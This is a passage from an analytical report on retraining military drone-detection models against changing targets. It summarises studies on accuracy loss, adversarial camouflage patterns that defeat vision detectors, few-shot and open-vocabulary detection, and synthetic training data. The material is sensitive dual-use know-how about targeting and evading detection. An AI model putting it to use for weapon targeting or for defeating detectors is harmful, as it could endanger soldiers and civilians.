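| Choose data | Filters footage by height and camera, ranks live streams (Ukraine) | Decide what is new and relevant, check strike videos |
| Set labelling rules | Checks that files follow the format (Russia) | Write the rules, settle doubtful cases |
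| Train and shrink | Runs the training (Ukraine), shrinks the model (AMMO) | Write the code, interpret results |
| Test and set the threshold | Scores models on fixed footage (Ukraine) | Build the test set, choose the threshold |
| Release | Sends the update to devices (Zvook) | Decide that it is good enough |
| Repair the pipeline | None of the programmes reports any automation | All of it |

Updates can already be delivered without engineers, and of the remaining steps, training comes closest to running without them. Both steps are repetitive and have a clear result. Software helps detect failures and choose data, but people tell it what to look for, which is hardest to specify in advance when an opponent does something new. None of the programmes has automated writing labelling rules, deciding whether to release an update, or making repairs to the pipeline like the one Avengers needed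 when its road cameras stopped being useful.

Two kinds of human work remain. Drawing boxes and checking strike videos takes many people but little training, so a government could replace anyone who refused. Writing the rules, diagnosing failures and rebuilding the pipeline takes few people. Shared platforms reduce the number needed per model further, because more than 30 Ukrainian companies now use the Avengers team's labelled frames. A refusal by that team would be much harder to work around. It would also matter if Palantir withdrew the software that the Dataroom runs on.

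## Experiments on how far accuracy falls when targets change

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses by testing it on images like those it learned from, then on images from changed conditions. A few also retrain the model and test it a third time. Ukraine's reported 70% detection rate for Avengers is a single figure, so it cannot show how much accuracy the system loses when Russian forces change something.

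### Landmines in another country

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find two types of small mine lying on the ground. They trained the detectors on photographs of harmless mines taken in Italy, then tested each one on other Italian photographs and on photographs from the United States. Every detector was less accurate on the American photographs. The table gives loose AP, recall and speed on a data-centre chip for five of them.

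| Detector | AP, Italy | AP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 Nano | 84.7% | 30.7% | 79% | 26% | 622 |
| YOLOv12 Small | 90.8% | 47.0% | 85% | 40% | 401 |
| RT-DETR XLarge | 78.8% | 18.7% | 70% | 18% | 110 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5% | 74.6% | 79% | 58% | 52 |
| RF-DETR Large | 88.0% | 79.9% | 81% | 68% | 22 |

The Italian scores did not predict which detectors would fail in the United States. YOLOv12 Small was the best of all 35 in Italy and lost almost half its AP in the United States. RF-DETR Large lost only 8 points, but it has 45 times as many weights as YOLOv8 Nano and is 28 times slower, so it would be hard to fit on a small attack drone. Size alone does not explain the difference, because RT-DETR XLarge is also large and lost 60 points. A team could therefore avoid some retraining by choosing a detector that loses less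 accuracy in new places, but it would need test images from somewhere new to identify one.

The vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance all changed along with the country, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered accuracy. The researchers also did not retrain on American photographs.

Part of the accuracy loss in the original version of this dataset came from a clerical error that swapped the codes for the two mine types in the American labels. Five YOLOv8 models averaged 10% against those labels, and the same detections averaged 35% once the researchers corrected the codes. An automatic alarm triggered by falling accuracy would have started retraining because of this error.

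Detectors can also lose accuracy as places change over the years. *Constellation Dataset* (2024) used a camera high above one city intersection. Detectors trained on 2023 images did significantly better on other 2023 images than detectors trained on images from 2019 and 2020. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) found that a 2017 model for trail cameras had become less accurate by 2019 because the scenery around the cameras had changed. The loss was larger by day than at night, when backgrounds look much the same. The researchers' software measured the background change at each site and automatically started retraining when the change was large enough. This method suits a fixed camera, but a drone's background is new on every flight.

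### Drone sounds at the front

In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) tested a model from Zvook, the Ukrainian microphone network, on recordings of small drones. Its F1 was 96.4% on winter recordings from test ranges and combat zones. On spring recordings from new places in combat zones, F1 fell to 69.1%, and the share of drone recordings it detected fell from 94% to 60%.

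The drones probably changed less between winter and spring than their surroundings did. Drone recordings from the two seasons largely overlapped on the researchers' measures, while the background noise formed separate groups. A unit can record background noise at any hour without waiting for an enemy drone, so this kind of loss of accuracy may be quicker to repair than one caused by a new type of drone.

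### Thermal and night images

The evidence on thermal and night cameras is weaker. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, altered 1,700 drone photographs of military targets in four ways and trained a separate detector on each version. Loose AP was 60.3% on grey images, 68.0% on simulated thermal images, 70.1% on simulated night vision images and 69.4% on images with slight fog and blur.

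The researchers made all four versions with image filters. Their thermal images show brightness in false colours instead of heat, and their night images are the grey ones with more contrast and a green tint. The night images contain no information that the grey ones lack, yet the detector scored ten points higher on them, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would work with real cameras. Each detector was also trained and tested on the same kind of image, so the experiment did not measure how far accuracy falls when the kind of image changes.

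Real thermal cameras also perform poorly in some conditions. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) examines detection of flying drones under thermal crossover, when an object is about as warm as its background and fades from the image. A unit that switched to thermal cameras to see past paint would still need training images from different times of day.

### Patterns tested on a computer

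A camouflage net hides a vehicle from both people and software. An adversarial pattern is a printed design that lowers a detector's confidence but leaves the vehicle visible to people. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) proposed such patterns for aircraft and other objects that are hard to cover quickly. If software screens the video first, the operator never sees the objects it misses.

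Most tests insert the pattern into images digitally. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. Its average precision (AP) fell from 56.2% on ordinary images to 6.0% on images with a pattern made to defeat it. A random pattern of the same size lowered AP to 20.0%, so most of the loss did not require a specially designed pattern. Simulated weather alone lowered AP to 34.2%.

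*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also tested YOLOv3, which had a loose AP of 89.6% on a plain simulated car. Four earlier camouflage patterns lowered this to between 40% and 87%, and the paper's own pattern lowered it to 2.9%. The effect on this one detector therefore ranged from very small to nearly total, depending on the pattern.

### Patterns on real objects

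Woo and Lee also printed their patterns, put them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up at one site and 60 metres at another. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the pattern, the site and the light. The type of pattern that had worked best in computer tests was among the weaker ones outdoors.

Such a fall hides a car only if it takes the car's score below the confidence threshold. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.4. At 20% of normal confidence the car scores 0.18 and the detector misses it, but at 75% it scores 0.68 and the detector still reports it.

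Other physical tests used model vehicles. The work on gradient calibration used 1:24 scale cars, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected its patterns onto physical models. These tests are cheaper than painting a truck, but they leave out mud, vibration and the drone's movement. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns designed within practical limits were easier to apply but less effective than unrestricted ones.

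### Detectors that the pattern's makers did not use

Woo and Lee assumed that the pattern's designer had full knowledge of the detector. An enemy army rarely does, so researchers also test patterns on other detectors.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that patterns fitted to a single detector worked much less well on detectors with a different design. Its own pattern, designed to work on more detectors, pushed confidence below 50% in about 80% of simulated images, even on detectors not used to make it. On a 1:18 model car, the share of images was 71% to 73%. In the *In-the-Wild* experiments, loose average precision on unfamiliar detectors fell by at least 47.1%.

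*PADetBench* (2024) compared many detectors and found that physical-style attacks reduced average recall for vehicles by up to 50%. The detectors that scored best in ordinary tests were not always the most robust, which was also true in the landmine tests. A side with several detectors of different designs could respond to a new pattern by switching models, which is faster than retraining if another model still works.

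### What this implies for striped trucks

The experiments make it plausible that the black-and-white stripes on Russian trucks reduced some detectors' accuracy. Russian workshops presumably did not have the weights of Ukrainian models, so Woo and Lee's random pattern is a closer comparison than their most effective one. The random pattern reduced accuracy a lot, but only in a digital test of an old detector on aerial images of cars.

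AP per image also overstates how well a truck is protected on video. A drone that films a truck for five seconds at 25 frames a second records 125 frames. If the detector recognises the truck in one frame in ten, it still flags the truck about 12 times, and an operator needs only one flag. But neighbouring frames look alike, so misses will often come in long runs, and a pattern could still hide a truck for the whole pass.

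A successful pattern can also draw attention. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested 24 patterns on cars, vans, trucks and buses. Their effectiveness depended strongly on their opacity, and Van Etten questioned whether they were truly camouflage. This supports Newdick's suggestion that Ukraine could train models to look for the stripes.

None of these tests included an inflatable decoy, so they give no estimate of how many false targets a detector would accept.

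### How much retraining restores

Stein and colleagues ran the most relevant test of regaining lost accuracy. They measured how much camouflage reduced their detector's accuracy, then used image-editing software to add camouflage to its training photographs and retrained it. In a further version, they adapted the software using 14 to 37 real examples of each kind of camouflage and raised the share of edited images from a quarter to half. The table gives strict AP on real photographs.

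| Test photographs | Before retraining | After retraining | After retraining, further version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged | 86.6% | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| Foliage | 54.1% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Netting | 60.4% | 74.8% | 72.3% |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4% | 70.9% | 79.8% |
| All camouflaged | 56.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |

The first retraining used no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles and recovered 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage. Stein and colleagues tested only one type of detector, so another might recover more or less.

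Vilhurin and colleagues recovered a similar share, 13 of the 27 points lost, by changing the method. They raised the spring F1 from 69.1% to 82.2% with the same training recordings as Zvook's model. One change, mixing background noise into the training clips, raised the share of drones that an intermediate version caught from 45% to 77%, but also caused more false alarms. More data would not have replaced this engineering work. The final system scored 81.1% with 441 recordings of small drones in the training set and 82.2% with 4,648. The extra recordings probably helped so little because all the training recordings came from tests away from the fighting.

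The formula for an opponent who changes in steps assumed that each update restores full accuracy. In the earlier example, the model finds 80% of targets when current and 50% when out of date. If an update recovers only half of the loss, the retrained model finds 65%. With an update in service for five-sixths of each cycle, the average is 62.5% instead of 75%. Faster retraining cannot close that gap, but better training methods might.

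These experiments don't show how many new images it would take to recover all the lost accuracy, because nobody retrained a detector on increasing numbers of real photographs of a new disguise. Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images for striped trucks therefore remains untested. The results so far suggest that a detector can regain the first half of its lost accuracy with few or no new photographs, and that the variety of training images matters more than their number.

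### Whether a new disguise displaces old ones

Retraining a model on a new disguise can make it worse at recognising old ones, which engineers call forgetting. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated rounds of disguise and retraining, using images of people instead of vehicles. In each round, they made new patterns to defeat the current YOLOv10 detector, then retrained the detector on images containing those patterns.

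In one series, the researchers made three patterns per round and trained each detector only on the newest ones. Each detector learned to resist those, but its successor did worse on them. Keeping all the earlier patterns in the training set eliminated this forgetting. The detectors' strict AP on ordinary images stayed at 58% to 59%, so a test without patterns would not have revealed the lost resistance.

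Even the detectors trained on every earlier pattern recovered only part of their accuracy when a newer one appeared. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, collected 94 types of pattern in 94,000 images and used them to improve existing defences by 15% on loose AP, but attackers who adapted to a defence could still get past it.

Stein and colleagues found a milder version of the same conflict. Retraining did not harm recognition of uncamouflaged vehicles, but the version that did best on multi-spectral covers scored 11 points lower on foliage than the other. A program can test every update on stored images of old disguises without an engineer, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy on an old disguise to give up for accuracy on a new one.

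### Face masks in 2020

The targets of face recognition changed suddenly when people began wearing masks in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition software before and after developers had time to respond. It drew masks digitally onto existing photographs and checked whether each algorithm could match the masked face to an unmasked photograph of the same person.

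In July 2020 NIST reported on 89 face recognition algorithms from before the pandemic. The best of them failed to match about 0.3% of unmasked faces and about 5% of masked ones, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. At the end of November NIST added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. Some developers had cut their error rates by as much as a factor of 10, and the best algorithms failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces.

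Much of the recovery thus took eight months or less, although even the best algorithms still made several times as many errors on masked faces as on unmasked ones. NIST tests finished software, so its results don't show how many images or engineers the developers needed, or how much of the gain came from retraining alone. NIST kept testing masked faces after 2020, but the later results reflect general progress as well as the response to masks. The developers also had an easier task than an army does, because people did not choose their masks to defeat the latest algorithm.

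## Experiments on models that need few or no new examples

To avoid waiting for examples of a new disguise, researchers have tried open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words, and few-shot learning, which adapts a model using a handful of labelled examples.

### Matching a picture to a phrase

An open-vocabulary detector converts both pictures and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Tsourveloudis (2026) explains in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* that developers first train such models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The training adjusts the model's weights until each picture's vector is close to its caption's vector. The detector can then compare a region of a new picture with any phrase.

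The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a region with vector r and a phrase with vector t,

similarity = (r · t) / (|r| × |t|)

Here r · t is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and |r| and |t| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The region gets the label of the most similar phrase if the similarity is above a threshold.

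Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and single numbers rarely have a simple meaning. Suppose there were only three, standing for a truck-like shape, dull greens and browns, and pale or bright colours. A user types three phrases, which have the vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "army truck", (0.8, 0, 0.6) for "civilian truck" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "hay bale". All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity is r · t. A green truck with r = (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with "army truck".

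| Region | Vector | "army truck" | "civilian truck" | "hay bale" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green army truck | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| The same truck with black-and-white stripes | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The detector still recognises the striped vehicle as a truck but gives it the wrong label. The user can add the phrase "truck with black and white stripes", which requires one new vector and no training. Some small detectors, such as YOLO-World, calculate the phrase vectors in advance and merge them into their weights, so the chip on the drone never processes text. A soldier could add a phrase without an engineer. Whether the phrase works depends on how well the pretraining covered things that look like the target.

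### Civilian models on unseen military footage

Public models may already have been trained on the pictures that researchers use to test them. Liezenga and colleagues, who work at the research institutes TNO and Fraunhofer, the arms maker Rheinmetall and several other European organisations, ruled this out by testing on footage that their consortium had recorded and never released. The footage consists of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 boxes around people and 5,269 around vehicles, including T-72 tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers, cars and vans.

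The study tested six versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and two variants of DETR, a newer design. YOLO-World was the only open-vocabulary model. Each detector was tested as downloaded and again after fine-tuning on pictures of Chinese cities taken by civilian drones. The table gives loose AP for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Filmed from the air, as downloaded | From the air, fine-tuned | Filmed from the ground, as downloaded | From the ground, fine-tuned |
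|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 X | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |
| YOLO-World X | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| D-FINE DETR M | 16.9% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| RT-DETR R50 | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| RT-DETR R101 | 18.7% | 25.8% | 29.7% | 21.9% |

On all the footage combined, YOLO-World scored 27.1% without fine-tuning, close to the 29.3% of the best detector, RT-DETR R101. Fine-tuning on civilian pictures improved every type of detector on footage shot from the air and worsened every type on footage shot from the ground.

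Small objects were the main difficulty in aerial images. No detector reached 10% on strict AP for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The detectors worked with pictures 640 pixels wide, in which a seven-metre tank falls below that limit once the picture shows more than 140 metres of ground. By contrast, every detector scored at least 58% on large images of people before fine-tuning.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on data from the military setting is still crucial. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not train any detector on part of their own footage. The low scores show that the civilian models were inadequate, but not how much military examples would have improved them or how many would be needed. The consortium collects such data and recommends spending more on it, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

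The test was also lenient about vehicle type. To compare models with different class lists, the researchers merged all vehicles into one class, so a detector that labelled a tank as a bus, a train or a boat got full credit.

### Naming the type of vehicle

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP-type models could name military vehicles without further training. These models match a whole picture to a phrase and do not draw boxes around objects. They had to choose among 18 vehicle types, such as the T-72, the T-90 and the Leopard 2. Accuracy ranged from 31.0% to 88.5%, compared with about 6% for guessing, and the largest model was the most accurate. The pictures came from public sources, so some may already have been in the models' training data.

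They then trained only the final layer of a model that scored 55.6%, using 16 pictures per type, and its accuracy rose to 88.0%. Under simulated snow, however, it kept an average of only 36% of its clear-weather accuracy, compared with 54% before the training. That works out to an average accuracy in snow of about 32% after training and 30% before, so the extra pictures added about 32 points in clear conditions but only about 2 in snow.

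Distance also affects accuracy. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, who worked partly at the US Army Research Laboratory, had YOLO-World search for the word "vehicle". They then cut out each region it found and asked a large general-purpose model to name the object. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 67% to 74% of military vehicles correctly at one or two kilometres, depending on the wording of the question, but only 34% to 36% at three to five kilometres. In simulated rain, it labelled a tank as a boat because of the water around it. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't recover details the camera did not record.

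YOLO-World found unfamiliar vehicles more easily than it named them. It often placed a box correctly around one even when the researchers gave it the wrong name to look for. But its confidence in those boxes was only a few hundredths or thousandths, so an ordinary threshold would have discarded them.

### Eighty phrases from the air

Tsourveloudis tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite pictures with 86,558 objects in 80 categories. All five had been trained mainly on pictures taken from the ground. The best, OWLv2, found 25% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. YOLO-World and a similar fast detector found at most 2%.

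Grounding DINO, a larger detector, found only 218 objects when Tsourveloudis gave it all 80 phrases at once. When he gave it only the phrases for objects in each picture, about three on average, it found up to 3,409. He concludes that the detector's main problem was confusion among similar phrases, and some categories do overlap, such as "vehicle" and "small car". But even with the short lists Grounding DINO missed 96% of the objects, so fixing the phrases would not have made it useful. The fixed confidence thresholds may explain some of the misses.

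A drone unit that cares about five types of vehicle could also use a short list of phrases, but it would not know in advance what each picture contains. If the list has no phrase for a tractor, the detector may label a tractor as "tank".

### What ten examples add

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of few-shot learning. It contains 100 sets of pictures of kinds that are rare on the internet, from X-rays to aerial views, with 564 classes in total. In the few-shot test, a model gets ten labelled objects per class. The table gives strict AP for models with no examples and with ten per class.

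| Detector | Examples per class | All 100 sets | Aerial sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0 | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| SAM 3 | 0 | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv8 nano | 10 | 20.1% | 13.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 10 | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| SAM 3 | 10 | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 10 | 41.9% | 41.5% |

The scores without examples are low because the pictures are unusual. On COCO's everyday photographs, the open-vocabulary detector in *VL-DINO* (2026) scored 50.0% without any examples. The table's scores for Meta's SAM 3 come from *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presented the model, reported scores about a point higher.

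Ten examples roughly doubled the scores of the large detectors, and Yu and colleagues then gained another six points over SAM 3 by changing how they trained. Much more data still helps. With all the training pictures, the tiny YOLOv8 nano reached 54.9%, and the largest version tested in *RF-DETR* (2025) reached 63.5%. Ten examples took detectors about two-thirds of the way to that best score. The collection has about 2,400 labelled objects per class on average, including those in the test pictures.

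If disguised vehicles followed the same pattern, needing only ten examples would shorten the wait considerably, to less than two days for a unit with six sightings a day. But these sets test unfamiliar classes, and a repainted truck still belongs to a class the model knows. Recognizing it could be easier, because the model has already learned the truck's shape, or harder, because the owner chose the paint to mislead the model.

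Few-shot training is also unpredictable. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a spread of 20% to 28% between runs with different random seeds on this kind of task. A unit that trains once may get a good or a bad model by chance, and ten pictures are too few to tell which. The benchmark's designers can tell because they have a large labelled test set for every class.

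Yu and colleagues used one automatic recipe for all 100 datasets, with no manual tuning. The software trains part of the detector first, then the rest when progress stalls. This is good evidence that training can run without an engineer once someone has written the recipe. Preparing the data still took human work, and Robicheaux and colleagues spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the 100 datasets, about 17 hours each. They had GPT-4o draft the labelling instructions, but it often relied on the class names instead of the pictures, so people corrected the drafts.

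### Changing the description instead of the weights

Some methods use new examples without training on them. SAM 3 accepts a box around one object as a prompt and looks for all similar objects. On COCO, one such example raised its score from 58.8% to 76.8%, although Carion and colleagues measured this only on pictures that contained the object. An operator who spotted a striped truck could mark it the same way.

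Software can also rewrite the text. In *DetPO*, Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) had a large model write a description of each class and test it on the ten examples. They had the model broaden the description when it missed an object and narrow it after a false alarm. In one volleyball example, the model dropped the words "black jersey" after a miss and added "actively jumping" after a false alarm. The same procedure might drop the colour green from a description of Russian trucks.

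On 20 of the 100 sets, this rewriting raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL from 11.9% to 21.6% and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 23.8% to 26.4%. On the aerial sets, Gemini's score fell slightly to 26.2% after the rewriting, while SAM 3 scored 32.3% from the class names alone.

### Empty fields and hidden objects

Most drone footage shows no target, so a detector must report nothing on most frames. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding pictures of unrelated subjects to their test sets. Every fine-tuned detector performed worse because it gave overly high confidence scores to things it should have ignored, and the problem grew with fewer training examples.

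The risk is greatest with software designed to find camouflaged objects. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, point out that researchers usually train and test it only on pictures that contain one. Chen's team assembled 16,245 pictures, including empty backgrounds and objects in plain sight. A leading method called RUN marked a camouflaged object in 95% of the empty pictures and in every picture of a plainly visible object. USCNet, whose developers had included such pictures in their data, did so in 20% of the empty pictures and 78% of those with a plainly visible object.

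Insects and spiders are common in this collection, so the rates do not carry over to vehicles, but they do illustrate the scale of the false-alarm problem. If 10 frames in 10,000 contain a hidden vehicle and the software marks 20% of the empty ones, an analyst gets about 2,000 false alarms and at most 10 real finds.

Training on pictures without targets reduces these errors. Chen and colleagues significantly lowered false alarms with a model that first decides whether the picture contains an object and then whether the object is camouflaged. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 with phrases for things that were similar to the picture's contents but not in the picture. This raised its score for deciding whether an object is present from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An army can photograph empty tree lines at any time, just as it can record background noise for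 microphones.

### A large model as teacher

The most capable models run in data centres. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per picture on one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which no small attack drone could carry. But a large model can teach a small one, in four steps:

1. The large model searches new footage for a phrase or a marked example and draws boxes.
2. Another model, or a person, checks the boxes.
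3. The small detector trains on the checked pictures.
4. The small detector runs on the drone, and the large model stays on the ground.

The YOLOv8 nano scores show why this is attractive. The model scored 20.1% with ten examples per class and 54.9% with the full data, which was well above the score of any large model with ten examples. A small detector can do well if something supplies it with enough correct labels.

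Carion and colleagues tested whether AI can supply labeled examples. They kept all food and drink pictures out of SAM 3's training, then had it label new food and drink pictures while other AI models checked the labels. Training on these labels eventually worked as well as training on labels that people had helped make. Labels that skipped the AI check were much worse.

Food is far more common in internet pictures than camouflaged howitzers, so the teacher started with an advantage. In new subject areas, the AI checker that judged the quality of each outline worked well without extra training, but a second checker, which looked for missed objects, needed some labels from people. The second checker matters most for disguised targets. If a new net hides a vehicle from both the teacher and the second checker, the method fails in the same way as self-labelling.

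### Recognising new paint without flagging civilians

In the example with three phrases, the stripes moved the truck from "army truck" to "civilian truck". A user could avoid the problem by searching for "truck", with the vector (1, 0, 0). The green truck and the striped truck then both score 0.80, but so does a white delivery truck with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). Because the search ignores colour, it matches the striped truck but no longer separates military trucks from civilian ones.

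Suppose a road carries 10 striped army trucks and 90 civilian trucks. A narrow model, trained on green army trucks, finds 2 of the striped ones and wrongly flags 1 civilian truck. A general model finds 80% of all trucks, or 8 army trucks and 72 civilian ones. An operator who looks at all 80 can easily pick out the striped ones, but a drone that chooses its own target would be choosing from a set that is 90% civilian.

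De Cubber's remark to RFE/RL about military buses and school buses describes this trade-off. Developers who keep a model narrow to protect civilians also make it easier to fool with paint, so they have to retrain it more often. An army that cared less about civilian deaths could use a more general model and retrain it less. A general model can recognise a school bus, since "yellow school bus" is the sample phrase in the SAM 3 paper. The danger arises when a military vehicle and a civilian one differ only in features that the enemy can repaint.

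Training can ease the trade-off. Pictures of civilian trucks are plentiful, and a model that learns from many of them may rely on details that paint doesn't change, such as the shape of the cab or the ground clearance. This would not help if an army drove ordinary civilian trucks. Another option is to use a general detector on the drone and a large model on the ground to identify what it finds. Ranasinghe and colleagues combined detection and identification in this way, using the general category "vehicle" for the first and GPT-4o for the second. Splitting the work between drone and ground requires a video link, which jamming can cut.

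None of the three military studies measured the size of the trade-off. Liezenga and colleagues counted the detection of any vehicle as correct, and acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge whether it was a threat. Van Woerden and colleagues used 18 vehicle types, none of them civilian. Ranasinghe and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which does not distinguish mistaking one tank for another from mistaking a tractor for a tank. A useful test would be to film repainted army trucks and civilian trucks on the same roads and report how many of each the detector flags.

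## Experiments on training with synthetic images

Teams could also generate synthetic images of a new disguise instead of waiting for photographs. If these images worked as well as photographs, a team could train a detector on the day a disguise appeared, or earlier.

### How software makes training pictures

In 3D rendering, someone builds a digital model of a vehicle and places it in a scene, and software calculates what a camera would record. The vehicle's position in the scene is known, so every picture comes with an exact box and label. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) simulated radar images of ten ground vehicles at every half degree of rotation and from three heights, which gives 2,160 images per vehicle.

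Rendered surfaces are usually too clean, and *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that synthetic images vary less in fine detail than photographs do. A detector may also learn to rely on rendering artifacts that don't appear in real photographs.

Domain randomisation deals with this by randomly varying texture, light, background and pose, often well beyond realistic limits, so that real images resemble one more variation. Several studies reviewed by Hofmeijer and colleagues found that adding variety helped more than adding realism. A gap remains because the software varies only the features that someone thought to include.

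Diffusion models need no 3D model. They learn to remove random noise from pictures, then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a text description. The results look like photographs, but general models have been trained on few pictures of military vehicles and get details wrong. They also follow instructions about viewpoint loosely. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) asked the diffusion model FLUX for a vehicle half hidden behind boulders, but it tended to show the vehicle in full view, from the front or slightly to one side.

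### How many photographs synthetic pictures can replace

Fokkinga and colleagues compared these sources on 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard, the T-90 and the BTR-80. They trained detectors on 8 or 24 real photographs per type, adding 150 rendered pictures per type, 150 from FLUX, or both, and tested every detector on the same 449 real photographs. They first adapted FLUX to each vehicle type using only the same real photographs. In a further version, they used outlines of the rendered vehicles to control the pose in FLUX's pictures. The table gives loose AP.

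| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX only | 48.8% | 57.7% |
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and rendered | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Real, rendered and FLUX | 79.1% | 88.4% |
| Real, rendered and FLUX with outlines | 82.7% | 89.3% |

A detector trained only on rendered images scored 26.6%. Adding eight photographs per type raised the score to 77.8%, closing more than four-fifths of the gap to the score with 24 per type. With every synthetic source included, eight photographs per type did about as well as 24 without synthetic images, so the synthetic images replaced two-thirds of the real ones.

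Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022) estimated in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* that synthetic images could cut the need for real ones by up to 70%, with the largest savings when real images made up 5% to 20% of the mixture. In a warehouse test with pallets, *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found that models trained on up to 500 synthetic images did far worse than models trained on 160 real ones.

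Researchers don't fully understand why a few photographs help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the photographs stop the detector from relying on flaws in the synthetic pictures. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real pictures differ from those trained on synthetic ones mainly in their last layers, which a few examples may be enough to correct.

For a unit with six sightings a day, needing 8 photographs instead of 24 would cut collection from four days to a day and a third. This estimate is optimistic for a drone unit because the photographs came from the web and were mostly close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find. The experiment also trained the detector to recognize vehicle types, not new disguises on familiar vehicles.

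### Thermal images

Thermal pictures are harder to simulate because a colour photograph doesn't show whether an engine has been running or how long the sun has warmed the road. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained software to turn colour drone pictures into thermal ones, using three collections that contained both. They then converted colour pictures from two other collections, trained vehicle detectors on the converted pictures, and tested the detectors on real thermal images. One new collection resembled the original three, but drones had filmed the other from 5 to 20 metres up, much lower than most of the original footage. The table gives the detectors' strict AP.

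| Training pictures added from the new collection | Similar collection | Low-altitude collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Colour | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| Grey copies of the colour pictures | 59.3% | 33.7% |
| Best simulated thermal | 60.1% | 40.6% |
| Best mixture of grey and simulated thermal | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| Real thermal | 67.5% | 52.3% |

The best mixtures gave 60% to 70% of the improvement from real thermal pictures. Grey copies contain no information about heat, yet they alone gave half of the improvement on the similar collection and 30% on the other. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the detector the new places and viewing heights. A unit with plenty of colour footage from a new sector but little thermal footage could use the colour footage this way.

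Adding images from one of the translation programs made the detector perform worse than adding none. The program sometimes moved the vehicles, so the boxes from the colour pictures no longer fitted them.

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, tested how well AI models detect flying drones from the ground. Their largest RF-DETR detector reached a strict average precision (AP) of 46.3% when trained on 20,000 synthetic images, 69.8% on 100 real ones and 71.3% on both. All eight RF-DETR and YOLO detectors did better with the 100 real images than with the 20,000 synthetic ones, and adding the synthetic images to the real ones raised AP by 1.5 to 6 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

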